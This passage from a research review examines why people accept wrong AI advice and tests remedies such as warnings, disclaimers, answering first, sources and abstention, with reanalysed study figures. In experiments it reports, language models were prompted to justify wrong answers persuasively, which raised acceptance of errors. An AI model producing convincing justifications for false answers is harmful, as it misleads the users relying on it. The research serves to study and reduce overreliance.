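| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings could easily have arisen by chance. The group told the AI was "20% wrong" did better than the group given no information, though clearly so only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

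The warning doesn't seem to have worked by correcting overtrust. At the end of the first experiment, students with no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent on average, but the true rate was 17 per cent. Like Skitka's students, they slightly underestimated the AI and still followed some of its obvious mistakes. They may have thought more highly of it at the start, but the warning may have worked just by reminding people to look at the cells.

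The general warning helped in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. The third experiment also shows that people can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. People who had used the AI without a warning then misclassified 24 per cent of the samples it used to get wrong, while people who had never used it misclassified 6 per cent of them.

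Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected people from this lasting effect, because those who read it had an error rate of 15 per cent, which was not detectably higher than 6 per cent. But it was not detectably lower than 24 per cent either, so the experiment does not settle whether the warning protected them.

The warnings did not change how people responded to correct recommendations. This is weak evidence that warnings are harmless, because the task was so easy that people made few errors without the AI. Someone who ignored the AI would still have agreed with nearly all its correct recommendations.

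*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle false AI answers and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In a trial it describes by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In research by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

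Telling people where an AI system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera and colleagues did this, it helped people detect the system's errors on three kinds of task. In Lee and See's terms, such descriptions improve the specificity of trust, while a general warning gives people as much reason to doubt good answers as bad ones.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

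*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of presenting advice from the language model GPT-4o. About 400 people answered law-school admission questions and estimated the number of objects in images, first alone and then with advice that was good half the time. Some saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. Others saw coloured highlighting on words that the model had given a low probability. A third group saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer themselves.

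The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the law questions when it differed from their own. The published rates also allow a rough signal detection analysis.

| Advice | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Discrimination (*d'*) | Acceptance threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
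| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

All three remedies led people to adopt less of the wrong advice, but only the disclaimer did so without also lowering their use of correct advice. This is surprising because the same disclaimer appeared under every answer and gave no clue about which answers were wrong. It could have helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice only by prompting them to examine the advice more closely. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested three remedies on two tasks and the disclaimer did not clearly improve people's use of advice on the estimation task.

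Highlighting mostly made people warier of all advice, possibly because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may split probability between two synonyms in a correct sentence, then assign high probability to a false date.

Leaving the answer implicit had a similar effect on the estimation task, where people had to do the last step of a calculation to find the AI's figure. The share who moved towards good advice at all fell from 91 to 67 per cent, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent. People's ability to tell good advice from bad hardly changed. They seem to have skipped the calculation and kept their own estimates.

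Blanchard and colleagues cite this research as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behaviour. That summary is too harsh for the law questions, where the disclaimer improved behaviour more than either of the more elaborate designs did.

### Answering before seeing the advice

If people accept wrong advice because it shapes their thinking from the start, they should resist it better when they answer before seeing it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested an early version of this idea using "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people must think before they accept its suggestion. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations. It helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, the most.

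*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested a simple form of cognitive forcing on trainee teachers in China. Participants read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. A panel of seven experts had decided which answers counted as correct. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

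Half of each participant's recommendations were misleading. One group answered before seeing each recommendation and could then revise, while the other saw the recommendation first.

| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

People who answered before seeing the AI's advice still benefited from good advice and avoided most of the harm from misleading advice. With good advice, both they and the people who saw the advice first did better than a third group that had no AI. With misleading advice, people who answered first did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse.

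They may still have lost some of that benefit. The difference after good advice could be due to chance, but the margin of error includes a loss of up to roughly 12 percentage points. Such a loss would matter because most real advice is better than Yan's. If answering first lowers accuracy by one point when the AI is right and raises it by 16 when the AI is wrong, it improves accuracy overall as long as the AI is wrong more than about 6 per cent of the time. If it lowers accuracy by 12 points when the AI is right, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time. Neither figure includes the extra effort of answering twice.

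The result fits anchoring, but it has another explanation. People who answered first had to study the scenario before they saw the advice, so they had already noticed evidence that contradicted it. Yan notes that the experiment cannot separate the effect of step order from the effects of thinking independently or committing to an answer.

The confidence ratings suggest that answering first prevented mistakes but did little to make people doubt the mistakes they still made. When participants were wrong, their average confidence was 63 out of 100 if they had answered first and 65 if they had seen the AI's output first. Overconfidence was lower in the group that answered first, at 17 points compared with 32, mainly because that group made fewer mistakes.

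### Showing advice only when it contradicts the user

Another way to protect independent judgement is to hide the AI's advice unless it contradicts the user's first answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people, who decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs. Participants judged some pairs alone, some with the AI's verdict beside the faces, and some with the verdict shown only if it contradicted their first answer.

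Showing the verdict only after a disagreement raised accuracy from about 94 to 96 per cent when the AI was right, but lowered it from about 72 to 62 per cent when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was seldom wrong, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 92.3 to 93.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kokje and colleagues attribute the loss to shared mistakes. In 26 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, participants had made the same mistake, so the system showed them nothing that might have made them reconsider. However, participants would probably have made most of those mistakes under any design, and seeing a wrong AI agree with them would not have helped.

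A more likely reason is that people are persuaded when the AI contradicts them. When the AI was wrong, 74 per cent of first answers were right, but people abandoned about one in six of those after the AI disagreed, which lowered accuracy by 12 points, to 62 per cent. When the wrong verdict appeared beside the faces from the start, accuracy was only about two points below the 74 per cent that people achieved alone. Each participant saw only about three wrong verdicts under each design, so these figures are imprecise.

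People were nevertheless good at deciding when to switch. After a disagreement, they adopted the AI's verdict 59 per cent of the time when it was right and 16 per cent when it was wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the figures were 34 and 20 per cent. People may have judged the advice so well because they can compare two faces themselves.

Letting people choose when to get advice works only if they know when they need it. In another of the experiments, participants could decide whether to see the AI's verdict. They asked for it on 27 per cent of the pairs and followed it more readily when they had asked, but overall accuracy did not improve.

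### Why explanations can make things worse

Explanations are meant to help users see whether an answer is sound, which works only if explanations of wrong answers look worse than explanations of right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct, using a right answer in some cases and a wrong one in others. The 308 participants rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses had no links to sources, the average ratings were almost identical, at 5.52 out of seven for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

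Explanations also made people less curious. When a correct answer came without sources, 71 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28 per cent if it had one.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when people checked facts that an AI had extracted from science articles. The researchers made 30 per cent of the facts wrong. To check them, participants had either the full article, three relevant passages from it, or an explanation by a language model. The table's rates for this experiment are calculated from overall accuracy and acceptance.

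| Study | What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |
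| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Irons and colleagues | Three passages | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Irons and colleagues | Explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

Explanations made people more willing to accept answers in both experiments but did little to improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because of the hard questions in that experiment.

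Trusting the explanations in the second experiment was more reasonable than it looks. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants thought they were getting an independent check. In fact, the researchers had instructed that AI to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected anyway.

A lower threshold for acceptance can help when the AI is usually right. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and 95 per cent of the extracted facts were accurate, people given explanations would judge about 95 per cent of the facts correctly, compared with 90 per cent for people given the full article. People given explanations also took less time, at 25 seconds per correct judgement compared with 46. Explanations do most harm when the AI is often wrong or when a missed error is much worse than a needless rejection.

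### When a check becomes easier

Some explanations do help people find errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One response said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory responses 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the consistent ones.

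Anyone who noticed those two numbers could reject the answer without knowing anything about South America. Like the highlighted maze paths that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested, the contradiction made the error visible. Most people still accepted the self-contradictory answers. The contradictions did not vary independently of the questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

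Sources were the only addition in that experiment that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. They give people evidence to compare with the answer, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference may not be due to the sources alone.

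The links also affected people who did not use them. Some participants wrote that answers with sources seemed more credible, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no sources. Judging an answer by whether it has sources is unreliable if a chatbot can attach irrelevant or invented sources to a false answer. The experiment used real, mostly accurate sources, so it does not show what happens when sources are invented or inaccurate.

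In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the retrieved passages cut the time per correct judgement from 46 seconds to 33, with no clear loss of accuracy. But the passages also led people to reject more correct answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may reject an answer when the passages do not contain enough to confirm it. Making answers easier to check can therefore cause underreliance if the evidence is incomplete.

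### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

A chatbot that answers every question equally readily gives users no sign of where it is weak. Declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong would give them that sign and make its remaining answers more reliable. Suppose an AI would get 80 of 100 questions right but declines to answer 20, including 15 it would have got wrong. It is then right on 75 of the remaining 80, or about 94 per cent. A user who always assumes 90 per cent reliability would go from overtrusting it by ten points to undertrusting it by about four.

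Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. The 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance. For half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two. All the advice was sound, so the experiment did not test whether abstaining protects people from errors.

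Among the 115 people who considered themselves most expert, those whose AI had sometimes declined to answer accepted 53 per cent of the final recommendations, while those whose AI had always answered accepted 38 per cent. Among the others, the figures were 68 and 73 per cent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

Because none of the advice was wrong, the experiment shows only that declining to give advice can reduce underreliance among people who think they know the subject. If those people also accepted more wrong advice, the remedy would make overreliance worse. Participants had read that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to be useful, but it declined at random, so they could not have learned from when it declined which questions were difficult for it.

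Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that the self-rated experts accepted more advice because they had less of it to evaluate. These participants did report less mental effort (2.1 out of five, compared with 2.6), but the researchers estimate that this difference accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance.

### What works on other biases

Psychologists have had some success against other biases by asking people to consider the opposite. In a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, people with strong views on the death penalty judged research about it more fairly if they asked themselves how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did not help. Mussweiler and colleagues later reduced anchoring among car experts by asking them why a suggested price might be wrong.

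Warnings about AI have a similar weakness to the instruction to be unbiased, because they tell people to be careful without telling them what to do. In research on AI advice, the closest equivalent to considering the opposite is showing people arguments for and against an answer, which misleads them less than a one-sided explanation does. But the AI supplied the opposing argument in that research. Requiring users to think of a reason why the AI might be wrong would be a closer comparison, and none of the remedies above did this.

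Training can also reduce some biases. In 2015, Morewedge and colleagues found that a single session with an educational game or video reduced several biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias, and that some of the improvement lasted at least two months. Research on AI advice has mostly tested feedback during the task, with mixed results. Shaw and Nave found that participants rejected more wrong answers when they received both feedback and payment, but clinicians in a study by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the AI's errors despite feedback after every case.

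Feedback may do less for overtrust than for other biases because it mainly teaches people how often the AI is right. If the AI is usually right, feedback should make them accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which participants who received feedback relied on the AI more after it had repeatedly been correct. To help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, training would have to teach them what its mistakes look like.

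Psychologists have found that people are less prone to base rate neglect when they see counts, such as "eight of the 107 women with a positive test have cancer", instead of percentages. The same format could show users how many of an AI system's flags are correct.

### Which causes fit the results?

Warnings had small and inconsistent effects, and participants who followed a faulty AI often had a fair idea of its error rate. These findings suggest that people accepted wrong answers mainly for reasons other than not knowing that AI makes mistakes. People may still overtrust a system when they have no chance to learn how accurate it is, as with the made-up film details.

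The results fit better with the idea that people who see an answer early think less for themselves, though anchoring remains possible. Answering first had the clearest benefit of any remedy, even though the answers were not numbers that people could adjust from. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking one group to guess within a few seconds before seeing the advice and another to study the problem without answering. A quick guess should be enough if the first answer protects people by replacing the AI's answer as their anchor, but studying the problem should work better if thinking protects them.

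Sources and visible contradictions reduced acceptance of wrong answers, so the effort of checking also matters. The appearance of an answer matters too, because one-sided explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. This is consistent with a fluency effect, though explanations may also persuade by argument. Paying people has had limited success, which suggests that many lack the knowledge or means to find errors even when they have a reason to try.

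This limits how much changing the user's behaviour can help. A trainee teacher can study a scenario before reading the advice, and most people can compare two faces. But a person who can neither work out an answer nor check it can only accept more or fewer answers overall, unless the system indicates which ones are doubtful.
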